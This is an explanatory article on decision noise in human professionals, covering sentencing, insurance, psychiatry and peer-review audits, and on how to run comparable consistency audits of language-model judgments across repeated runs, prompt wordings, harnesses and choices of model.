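# Auditing the consistency of AI judgments against that of human professionals

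## What decision noise is and how an AI system comes to have it

Decision noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. The idea comes from research on human professionals, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized it in their 2021 book *Noise*. Researchers measure noise with a noise audit, in which several people, such as doctors, underwriters or court judges, independently judge the same cases and researchers compare their answers. Language models, AI systems that produce text in response to a written prompt, now also grade, triage and make recommendations, and their answers vary too.

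In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, the court region around New York, read a set of identical case files and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each. On the first file, one judge chose three years in prison and another chose twenty years and a $65,000 fine. The disagreement extended beyond these two judges. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) ranked 45 sentences for that file. Twelve judges gave fifteen years or more, and twelve gave eight years and a $20,000 fine or less.

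A language model can be inconsistent in much the same way. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) prepared 500 questions from real disputes. Each set out the facts and the arguments of two parties, and the model had to decide who should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, leading models of 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, sometimes picked a different party when given the identical question again, even on the setting that should make their output most repeatable.

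### Noise and bias

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. Estimates of how long a kitchen renovation will take are biased if they are all too short and noisy if they differ from each other, and they can easily be both.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias and noise to target shooting. A biased team's shots cluster tightly away from the bullseye, while a noisy team's shots scatter all around it. From the back of the target, where the bullseye is hidden, nobody can tell which team has the better aim, but the scatter is still visible. An audit can therefore measure noise in sentencing or psychiatry, where the right answer may be unknown. The main limit of the method is that a model that returns the same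 wrong answer every time gets a perfect score.

Where a right answer does exist, the two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, roughly their typical distance from the average error. Suppose two clinicians predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and one guesses 7 days too many while the other guesses 1 day too few. Their average error is 3 days too many, so the bias is 3. Each clinician's error is 4 days from that average, so the noise is 4. The squared errors are 49 and 1, so the mean squared error is their average, 25, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (3² + 4²). Halving the noise would change the errors to 5 days and 1 day too many and lower the mean squared error to 13. Halving the bias instead would lower it only to 18.25.

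The equation holds because each error is the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average out to zero, so the cross term disappears when the squared errors are averaged. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, because it puts noise on an equal footing with bias. Reducing the larger of the two does the most to lower overall error.

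Noise cancels out in the average, because some judgments are too high and others too low, but each person receives a single judgment rather than the average. *Our Big Problem*, from Insurance Thought Leadership, reports Kahneman's example of one underwriter pricing a risk at $9,500 a year and another at $16,700, at an insurer where an audit found several times the scatter that executives expected. If the correct premium is the midpoint, $13,100, the insurer has made no error on average, even though both quotes are wrong. Sibony and Sunstein point out in *Noise* that a premium set too high loses business and one set too low loses money on claims, so both errors cost the insurer money. The harm is even clearer with prison terms, where three extra years for one defendant do nothing to make up for three years too few for another.

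Opposite errors cancel when they concern the *same* case and someone averages the judgments before acting. A second medical opinion helps in this way, provided the second doctor has not simply deferred to the first.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total scatter in the judgments of an organisation's interchangeable judges. Sibony and Sunstein break it into three parts, using the example of two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. The table below does the same with three invented cases and adds a second sitting, in which Judge A reviews the same files months later without recognising them.

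| Case | Judge A | Judge A, months later | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 6 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| Robbery | 10 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| Assault | 8 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Average | 8 years | 8 years | 5 years |

Level noise is the difference between judges in average severity. For example, one judge's sentences might average three years longer than another's.

Pattern noise is the disagreement between judges that remains after removing that difference in averages. If B were simply milder than A, B's sentences would be 3, 7 and 5 years, but B gives the fraudster 7 and the robber 3. B is therefore harsher than A on fraud, at least at A's first sitting, despite being more lenient on average. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three. This fits Partridge and Eldridge's finding that almost all the Second Circuit judges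 were severe in some cases and lenient in others, so removing a few notorious hardliners from the bench would have changed little.

Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions on the same case at different times. Judge A's average sentence is the same in both sittings, but the fraudster's sentence is a year longer in the second and the robber's is a year shorter. An audit that asks each judge only once cannot separate this from pattern noise, because a judge's lasting views about fraud and a bad day can both produce an unusual number in one cell. The Los Angeles Review of Books explains in its review of *Noise* that the book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, alongside a "stable" part. Separating the two is more useful for AI systems, because an auditor can easily ask them the same question again.

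The distinction predates the book. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) separated disagreement between judges from one judge's inconsistency over time, but their survey of 264 federal judges measured only the disagreement.

### From a prompt to a decision

When *Noise* was published, people expected software to remove noise from decisions. Sunstein (2022) wrote in *Governing by Algorithm?* that "Algorithms eliminate noise", which was a fair claim about the algorithms under discussion. A formula that adds points for age and prior convictions gives the same total whenever it receives the same inputs.

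Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's "decision" is the verdict in that answer.

Suppose that when the model is about to write its verdict, it gives "grant" a probability of 70% and "deny" 30%. If we submit the same application twice, the chance of getting two different verdicts is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

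The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the scores. At a temperature of 1, the example stays at 70 to 30. At 0.5, it becomes about 84 to 16, and the chance of a split verdict falls to about 26%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the answer is "grant" every time. In practice, the answer can still vary, partly because of small rounding differences when a server processes requests in changing batches.

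Lowering the temperature hides the uncertainty in a model's verdict but doesn't remove it. At temperature 0, the model prints "grant" both for the application where that verdict had a 70% probability and for one where it had 99%. Some researchers therefore measure the probabilities directly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), for example, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible verdict tokens. This is harder when a model writes out its reasoning first, because an early draw, such as "however" instead of "therefore", changes the text that all later probabilities depend on. Two runs can then reach the verdict with quite different probabilities.

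### The run, the prompt and the choice of model

Variation in an AI system's decisions has three sources. One is the run itself, since the same input can produce different decisions each time. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two models on 50 simulated clinical tasks, five times each with every input fixed, and compared the resulting orders. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed among the five runs in all 43. In 28 of these tasks the clinical content changed, such as a dose or a recorded value. In 26 the model placed an order on some runs and none on others. Near temperature zero, it placed orders in only 21 tasks, and its orders differed among runs in 11 of them. Both models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current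 systems.

Stronger models are far more consistent when they face a simple choice between two options. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to each of twelve models ten times, at a temperature of 1. Eleven of the twelve gave the same recommendation all ten times on the typical dilemma.

How often a repeated judgment changes depends largely on how close the call is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes of a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. The probabilities were rarely identical across all five passes, yet on one set of chemistry answers only about 3% of the verdicts ever changed, and every change was on an item whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. People also change their answers on close calls. When asked a second time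 to choose between two gambles with nearly equal expected value, they reverse their choice about a quarter of the time, according to the literature reviewed by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues in *Noise in Cognition*.

Numerical scores have no such cut-off to absorb small movements. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times over, and 44.7% of the variation in the scores came from repetition and not from differences between the questions. (That share depends on the questions chosen. Had the answers differed more in quality, the same wobble would have made up a smaller part of the total.)

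Differences in the prompt also cause variation. Two clerks may describe the same patient in different words, or one may include a medically irrelevant detail. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) tested this with four models that scored artificial patient records for the risk of hospitalisation. Clinically insignificant details destabilised the scores in all four, and the phrasing of the question had a separate effect that differed between models. Lowering the temperature does not remove this prompt-induced variation, because the changed wording shifts the probabilities from which the model samples.

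The remaining source of noise is the choice of model, and the terms used for human judges apply to it almost unchanged. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, three models graded the same outputs, and scores differed two to four times as much between models as they did over ten runs of one model. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, a difference that counts as level noise. Pattern noise occurs when two models rank the same cases differently, and the closest equivalent to occasion noise is variation between runs of the same model.

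In a courthouse, chance determines which of many judges hears a case. An organisation that sends every case to a single model, by contrast, has no level or pattern noise between judges until it switches models. Its judgments still vary across runs and prompts, and the model's systematic errors become a bias that applies to everybody.

Kahneman told Nesterak that noise cannot be identified in any particular judgment, only in a collection of them. Someone who asks a model a question once therefore cannot tell from its fluent answer what it would have said if asked again.

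### Variation that is not noise

The definition covers only unwanted variation because plenty of variation is fine, most simply when the facts differ. Two robbers may get different sentences because one of them carried a gun, and a model should change its recommendation when a new blood test arrives. Studies of sentencing before 1974 compared different judges on different defendants, so it was unclear how much of the disparity came from the judges and how much from the cases. Partridge and Eldridge avoided this problem by giving different judges the same file. Eliminating noise is also not enough to make judgments useful, since a judge who gives every defendant five years has no noise but ignores the facts of each case.

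Sometimes people want judgments to differ. Kahneman's example in the Nesterak interview is film reviewers, who would be pointless if they all agreed, and the same is true of a team assembled for its different expertise. His test is whether an organisation intends its members' judgments to agree. Sanborn and colleagues argue that randomness within a single mind is also useful, because it drives the search through alternative hypotheses. A high temperature can serve a similar purpose when a clinician wants ten candidate diagnoses. But this randomness doesn't help a patient whose treatment depends on which candidate happened to come out first, so the argument supports variation in the search much more strongly than variation in the final decision.

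It is harder to say whether disagreement about values is noise. Chandak and colleagues built their dilemmas so that both options were medically reasonable and each sacrificed something, such as a patient's autonomy or the patient's safety. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the 25 physicians' votes. Medical ethics has no official ranking of these values, so it would be wrong to call the minority mistaken. But the recommendation a patient gets still depends on who is on duty, and a hospital could reasonably regard that as noise and adopt a common policy. The models nearly always repeated their answers, but that doesn't settle whether the physicians' disagreement is noise. How much a model's answers varied on a case had almost no correlation with how much the physicians disagreed about it, so a consistent answer doesn't show that the case was easy.

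## How noise audits of professionals work and what they have found

Most organisations never see their own noise, because each case normally goes to one person and nobody learns what a colleague would have decided. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe how a financial services firm discovered its noise by accident, when a longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff in both were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but they returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. In a noise audit, an organisation deliberately gives the same cases to different people, using enough people and cases to measure how much they disagree.

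### The protocol

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give instructions for running a noise audit in an appendix to *Noise*. The organisation first picks a unit in which any member could take a given case and managers would expect roughly the same answer. People should be able to do the task from written documents and give their answer as a number, such as a price, a probability or a rating. Kahneman told Nesterak that the question has to be very precise. If auditors asked underwriters whether a client was "risky", they couldn't tell whether the underwriters disagreed about the client or about what the word meant.

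Experts in the unit's work then write the cases, partly to make them realistic. Sibony and Sunstein also expect people to attack any audit that finds a lot of noise, so they want the most likely critics to have written its cases. They judge the materials by whether people in the company, seeing the answers vary, would accept that real decisions vary too.

Before anyone judges a case, the project team asks the executives how far apart they expect two randomly chosen answers to be, how much disagreement they could tolerate, and what it costs to get a case wrong by, say, 15%. The team records their replies because there is no natural threshold at which disagreement becomes unacceptable, and people who have seen a result can easily believe they expected it. The executives also have to commit to accepting the findings. If they won't, Sibony and Sunstein see no point in continuing.

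All the qualified professionals in the unit then judge the cases at the same time, in separate places and without conferring. Their managers tell them only that the organisation is interested in how people reach their conclusions, and avoid the word "noise". Nobody in the organisation sees an individual's answers. Participants fill in a questionnaire about which facts mattered to them only after the last case, so that the questions cannot influence their judgments.

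Finally, the team computes the scatter of the judgments for each case, which it can do without knowing the correct answer. If each person has judged several cases, the team can also split the scatter into level noise and pattern noise.

### Underwriters and claims adjusters

Before the insurance audit described in *Noise*, the company's executives doubted that it had much of a noise problem. They wrote realistic cases for underwriters, who price financial risks such as a bank's losses from fraud, and for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will eventually cost. In all, 48 underwriters made 86 judgments, and 68 adjusters made 113.

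The headline figure is based on the difference between two people's quotes for the same case, divided by the average of those quotes. In Kahneman's example, quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which gives 55%. Sibony and Sunstein report that 55% was the median for underwriters, so half the pairs differed by more. The median for adjusters was 43%.

How large the gap sounds depends on the denominator. The same gap is 76% of the lower quote. On the book's measure, a quote that is double another differs from it by 67%, and the difference between two positive quotes is always less than 200%.

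Most of the company's executives had guessed 10% or less, which would mean quotes of about $9,500 and $10,500. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 senior executives from a variety of industries gave a similar answer when asked about expert judgments in general, with a median guess of 10%.

The 55% figure comes from one company. There are hundreds of pairs, but they come from only 48 people and a handful of cases (five per group according to the book's main text, four for underwriters and six for adjusters according to its endnote). The participants also made fewer than two judgments each on average, which is very few for separating level noise from pattern noise. The result shows that the quotes varied, but not whether a few underwriters quoted high prices for every client or whether they all disagreed about which clients were risky, and those problems call for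 different remedies.

### Federal judges and sixteen defendants

The sentencing audit by Clancy and colleagues allows that distinction, because every judge sentenced every defendant. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers spent about ninety minutes with each judge in chambers, presenting sixteen hypothetical cases on cards. One card described an accomplice in a bank robbery, aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who had pleaded guilty. Someone had used a weapon and seriously injured a victim, and the robbers took less than $1,000.

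Each card gave seven facts of this kind. The researchers used only opposite extremes, such as no record or a dozen arrests, and balanced them across the cards to estimate each fact's effect separately. On average, sentences were 66 months longer for bank robbery than for fraud, and a long record added 42 months.

The analysis covers 208 of the 264 judges, who gave 3,328 sentences averaging 7 years. Sibony and Sunstein report that the judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. In one case the average term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

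To see how the split into level and pattern noise works, take a single sentence from the book's illustration of the data. The average for Case C was 3.7 years. Judge 3 averaged 5 years over all sixteen cases, 2 years below the overall average of 7. If judges differed only in general severity, Judge 3 would have given this defendant 1.7 years. The actual sentence was 4 years, and the extra 2.3 years is a pattern error. Level noise is the standard deviation of the judges' averages, and pattern noise is the standard deviation of these leftover errors across the whole table. They combine like bias and noise:

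system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Clancy and colleagues attributed 45% of the variance in prison terms to the cases, 21% to the judges' average severity and 34% to interactions between judge and case. The largest interaction they identified involved the type of crime, as judges disagreed about how much worse robbery is than fraud.

Sibony and Sunstein convert these shares into years and get system noise of 3.4 years, with level and pattern noise at about 2.4 years each. These figures look too low. Before converting, they move 11 percentage points from the interactions to the cases, reasoning that some of the interaction is between facts on the card and so isn't noise. For example, a weapon might matter more when the offender has a record.

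The principle is right, but the adjustment counts the same thing twice, because the average sentence for a case already reflects everything on its card, including how the facts combine. The original sums of squares support this. The sum for the cases is 49,735, or 14.9 per sentence, which matches the variance of 15 that Sibony and Sunstein calculate from the sixteen average sentences. The total is 111,636, or 33.5 per sentence, so the cases account for 45% of the variance even with the combinations included, and the other 55% is noise. The 11 points are better explained by judges reacting differently to combinations of facts, and by chance.

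| Source of variation | Share in the original study | Standard deviation | Share in *Noise* | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 45% | 3.9 years | 56% | 3.9 years |
| Level noise | 21% | 2.7 years | 21% | 2.4 years |
| Pattern noise | 34% | 3.4 years | 23% | 2.5 years |
| System noise (level and pattern) | 55% | 4.3 years | 44% | 3.4 years |

(The book's 2.4 years for pattern noise comes from rounded inputs. Its own percentages give 2.5.)

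If sentences follow a bell curve, the average gap between two randomly chosen judges is 1.128 times the system noise, or about 4.9 years for the same defendant, rather than the book's 3.8. This figure is rough because real sentences have a long upper tail. After the correction, pattern noise is clearly the larger part of system noise, so making every judge equally severe on average would lower system noise only from 4.3 years to 3.4.

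The facts of the case had more effect on prison terms than on any other part of the sentence. They explained 4% of the variance in fines and 1% in time under supervision.

### What one judgment per case cannot separate

Each judge saw each card only once, so the 34% includes occasion noise as well as lasting differences between judges. Judge 3's extra 2.3 years, for example, might reflect a settled view of the crime or a bad mood that day.

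Having judges sentence the same cases a second time would separate the lasting part of pattern noise from the part that varies by occasion. If a judge's sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 2 years from one occasion to the next, the occasion variance would be 4. Subtracting that from the pattern variance of 11.4 leaves 7.4, so the lasting part of pattern noise would be 2.7 years instead of 3.4. Sibony and Sunstein treat all pattern noise as lasting. They admit that this is optimistic, but argue that experienced judges have fairly settled views on such cases. That is plausible, though nobody tested it in this study. Repeat audits are difficult with people because they tend to remember a striking case and repeat their earlier answer.

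Clancy and colleagues' figure of 4.3 years already includes an unknown amount of occasion noise, because the interviewers saw each of the 208 judges on only one day. Some of it may be counted as level noise, since a bad mood that lasted the whole interview would have raised all sixteen of a judge's sentences. It therefore doesn't quite follow that the results probably understate the true disparity, as Clancy and colleagues concluded after setting inconsistency over time aside.

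### Diagnoses and conference papers

Many professional judgments are categories rather than numbers, so researchers count how often two people agree. In one study that Sibony and Sunstein discuss, two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the illness only half the time. Psychiatry depends heavily on subjective judgment, but radiologists also disagree when they read images. In a study of mammograms, some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed half, and false alarm rates ranged from 1% to 64%.

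The mammogram figures measure errors as well as disagreement, because researchers knew which women had cancer. Part of the range may be level noise, since a radiologist who flags anything slightly doubtful will miss few cancers but raise many false alarms. A radiologist who is worse at reading the images will make more of both errors. The two ranges alone don't show how much of the variation comes from caution and how much from lack of skill, and a hospital would want to handle these differently.

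Raw agreement rates are also hard to interpret, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, illustrate this. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%).

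An author would probably care more about another number. The first committee accepted 44 papers, and the second committee rejected half of them. The overall agreement of 74% looks respectable mainly because both committees rejected nearly three quarters of everything. If each had picked the same number of papers at random, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, expresses the improvement over guessing as a share of the improvement that was possible:

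kappa = (74 − 61) / (100 − 61) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Their committees disagreed on 23% of them, and rerunning the process would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

Each of these decisions already pooled several reviewers' views, so individual reviewers presumably disagree more than the committees did. A tight limit on acceptances also forces committees to choose between papers of similar quality, where small differences of opinion decide the outcome. The two experiments are still unusually strong audits, because the papers were real and careers depended on the decisions.

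### Whether written cases exaggerate the scatter

Sentencing audits don't have that advantage. A judge in court hears the lawyers, sees the defendant and reads far more than seven facts. Judges given so little information have to fill in the gaps themselves, and one may imagine a frightened accomplice while another imagines an experienced one. Clancy and colleagues concede that more information might remove some of the disagreement, but they cite research in which people making sentencing and parole decisions relied on only about five factors or groups of factors.

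Sibony and Sunstein go further and suspect that courtrooms are noisier than the experiment. They argue that judges have more information to disagree about in real cases, and that the survey made consistency easier by presenting comparable cases one after another. Neither side bases its argument on measurements. The 1974 study of judges in the Second Circuit provides some evidence, because Partridge and Eldridge used pre-sentence reports, which judges also receive in real cases. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges still weren't unanimous on whether the defendant should go to prison.

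Because no one is actually being sentenced, bored participants may also answer carelessly, adding scatter that wouldn't exist in court. Clancy and colleagues checked for this by asking the judges later in the interview how much each fact ought to matter. The answers correlated strongly with the sentences, in some cases above 0.9, so the judges weren't answering at random. The researchers also compared their results with an analysis of actual sentences, and prior record was the most influential of four factors in both. These checks support the claim that judges weighed the cards much as they weigh real cases, but they don't establish that the amount of scatter is the same.

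Real sentences suggest that judges may differ less in court than in the survey. Sibony and Sunstein cite an estimate that in 1986 and 1987, before federal sentencing guidelines took hold, the expected difference between two judges' sentences was 17%, or 4.9 months. This difference concerns general severity, so it should be compared with the survey's level noise. Level noise of 2.7 years implies an average gap of about 3 years between two judges, or 43% of the average sentence, which is more than twice the percentage gap in court.

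The estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of judges. The estimate from real sentences compares judges in the same district office, while the survey covered the whole country, and Southern judges gave substantially heavier sentences than others. The cards also used extreme facts. Even so, the difference is a good reason not to apply the 4.3-year figure to real courtrooms. Clancy and colleagues ask readers to treat their figures as indicators, not precise measures of actual disparity. Pattern noise can't be checked in the same way, because two judges don't sentence the same real defendant.

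### Real caseloads and random assignment

Researchers often study real decisions because professionals won't sit for an audit. Zambrano (2025) explains in *The Judge Variable* that recruiting French judges to decide identical files was impractical, and that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion. In 1979, however, 264 American judges gave ninety minutes to such an exercise. The decisions in court records were made with full information and real stakes, but each judge decided different cases.

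Simple comparisons of judges' sentences are risky because the judges may have heard different kinds of cases. TRAC, a research centre that analyses US federal court records, found that in half of federal courthouses the judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more. In five courthouses the difference exceeded 60 months. Some judges may be that much harsher than their colleagues, but they may also have had more of the serious cases. TRAC acknowledges that special circumstances might account for some of the differences.

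If a court assigns cases at random, each judge receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases over time, so their grant rates can be compared fairly. Randomisation is better than adjusting for the facts on file because it also balances things that no database records, such as how credible a witness seemed. Grant rates will still differ somewhat by chance, but researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. If two equally generous judges each decided 100 randomly assigned cases and granted 45% on average, their grant rates would differ by more than about 14 percentage points only one time in twenty.

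Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in the United States, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If both had decided the same cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83%, the difference between the two rates.

Comparing judges' averages under random assignment reveals level noise but misses most pattern noise. Two judges who each admit 50% of applicants have the same average whether they agree about every applicant or about none. The method also works only for comparing judges whose cases are randomly assigned from the same pool, usually within one courthouse.

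Researchers can recover a little of the pattern noise by comparing groups of cases. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, used randomly assigned felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, to measure each judge's gaps in incarceration rate and sentence length between African American and white defendants. These gaps vary partly by chance, so the researchers simulated how much they would vary if race had no influence on sentencing. The real gaps varied significantly more than the simulated ones for incarceration rates, but not for sentence lengths. This method covers one characteristic at a time, whereas an audit with identical files picks up every difference in how judges react.

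Another approach is to model each judge's habits. Zambrano trained prediction models on 18,937 rulings about which parent a child should live with. Models trained on a single judge's past decisions scored up to 92.85% on F1, a measure of predictive accuracy, against 82.63% for a general model trained on at least twenty times as much data. This suggests that judges have stable individual habits, though using the best score from many models exaggerates the advantage. Judges in different regions may also see different families, so a model could be learning patterns in the local cases as well as the judge's habits.

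In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which releases a defendant without payment, and a secured bond, which requires money. In matched pairs of similar cases, the outcomes agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both and about 55% when different magistrates did.

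Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but that depends on the mix of cases. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the sample, and two people granting bonds at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time, mostly because both would refuse. The 55% is therefore not an estimate of how often two magistrates would agree on the same file. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative, because it indicates that each magistrate has habits the others don't share. The researchers also identified the kinds of cases on which particular magistrates disagree. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, which is what pattern noise would look like.

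Short decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age and pending cases, reproduced at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The researchers had first set aside the decisions that no good tree could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. They then read the hearing records for a sample of these, all of which would have looked like noise from the database alone. They traced every one to a clerical error, a charge in another county that was missing from the data, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned that wasn't in the database.

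## How to run the same audit on an AI system

A language model starts a new session with only the text it receives, so an auditor can submit one case a hundred times in separate sessions and treat every answer as a first reading. This makes occasion noise easy to measure. But the auditor also has to decide what counts as the judge, which is never in question when the judge is a person in a courthouse.

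### What counts as the judge

The judge could be the model alone, the model with one fixed prompt, or the whole product that staff use. This choice determines what the terms from human audits refer to in an AI audit.

| The judge is... | Level noise | Pattern noise | Occasion noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model | Some models score higher on average | Models differ on particular cases | Changes in wording and repeated runs |
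| A model with a fixed prompt | Some prompts produce higher scores on average | Prompts differ in their effect on particular cases | Repeated runs |
| The deployed product | Some products score higher on average | Products differ on particular cases | Repeated runs, staff's own wording and unannounced updates |

Suppose nurses type their own requests to a triage model, and one common wording produces urgency scores three points higher than another. If we count the model as the judge, this difference is occasion noise, because one judge gave different answers at different times. If we count each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge, it is level noise. The effect on patients is the same, but the remedy, giving all the nurses the same wording, is easier to see under the second description.

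*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) audited models as judges by comparing how seven providers' models scored the same texts on several qualities, such as sentiment. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance. The rest was noise, with 33.4% coming from some models scoring higher than others overall and 32.2% from differences between models that varied from text to text. Sentiment scores were much less noisy than average, with 74% of their variance coming from the texts. Noise also made up more than half of the variance in Clancy and colleagues' survey of federal judges, though the tasks are unrelated.

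An organisation that has already chosen its model has less use for those figures. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats the model as fixed, because people usually pick one on purpose, and the prompt as a random draw from the wordings they might have used. This is close to Kahneman's test of whether an organisation regards its judges as interchangeable. If the organisation would have been just as happy with another wording, any difference between the judgments the two wordings produce is noise.

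An audit of an AI product tests everything between the user and the model, as well as the model itself. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files through their public chat websites, because that is where people use them. The results therefore depend on the model, how each website reads a file, and the website's hidden instructions, and an outside auditor can't hold any of these constant.

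The software that gives an AI agent its instructions and tools, called a harness, can greatly affect the agent's results. Messing reanalysed results from 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. The published uncertainty ranges reflected only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing allowed for the choice of harness, the ranges overlapped for all 16 pairs.

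For decisions about patients or applicants, the deployed product is the best thing to audit, since its output is what reaches them. Testing the model with fixed prompts still helps identify where the noise comes from.

### Designing the audit

The auditor first draws real cases from the system's intended workload, including many borderline ones. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, illustrates why borderline cases matter. Five runs of one mid-range system produced an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of 32 scenarios, the system passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. An audit that used only the easy scenarios would have found almost no noise.

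Oversampling borderline cases exaggerates the noise in the overall workload, so the auditor has to reweight the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose borderline cases make up half of the audit but a tenth of real cases, and the decision changes between runs in 30% of borderline cases and 2% of the rest. The decision then changes in 16% of audited cases but only 4.8% of real ones.

Next come the prompts. The auditor writes several versions, and experts in the work confirm, before seeing any results, that all of them ask for the same decision. Messing requires the versions to share the same task or grading rules, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Four versions of a prompt for a multiple-choice test met this standard, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers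 were cut off. Marking those as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded it, since the 70% would have described a faulty form rather than sensitivity to wording. (If staff really do leave out such instructions, that is worth testing separately.)

An audit that uses only one prompt would miss noise from prompt wording. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, and would have been however bad the scores were. In simulations of a judge whose scores change only when the wording does, three wordings were enough to expose the problem and lowered average reliability to 0.865. But most estimates from individual simulated studies fell between 0.667 and 0.988, so three wordings are too few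 for a precise measurement.

The auditor then submits every version of every case several times, each in a fresh session with any memory feature turned off. Fresh sessions stop one case from affecting the next, but they don't replace repetition. *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment* (Yang, Meng and Shen, 2026) makes this point about a study in which ChatGPT rated medical imaging papers in separate sessions. The study didn't report rating any paper twice, so readers can't tell how much the ratings would have changed.

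Yang and colleagues want researchers to record the model version, prompt and sampling settings, along with a dated snapshot of the model and a fixed random seed where the provider offers them. Even a dated snapshot doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, Żatuchin (2026) warns that providers can alter the software that serves a model without changing its version name, and therefore compares results from different periods to check for drift.

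Keeping the raw answers is also important. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two responses was better, and some pairs became far more accurate. However, whenever their software failed to read an opening verdict, it recorded a vote for response A without saving the original text or noting the failure. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

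The audit should use the same temperature as the deployed system, because changing it can move noise from one source to another. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, asked Qwen3.6-27B to choose between pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the prompt. At a temperature of 1, two runs with the same input disagreed about 35% of the time. At 0, this fell to 0.6%, but their measure of the effect of wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. For example, if one wording favours answer A by 70 to 30 and another favours B by the same margin, then at temperature 0 the first always produces A and the second always B. Someone who tested only one of these wordings would wrongly conclude that the noise had gone.

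Finally, professionals who make such decisions in their own work should judge the same files independently and record their decisions in the same format. Shaik and colleagues compared the AI systems with people on simpler questions about Office files, and one system, Claude Opus 4.7, outscored the human participants on all three file types. But the researchers had selected these participants for general office skills, not expertise in any field, so their scores are not a human baseline for professional work.

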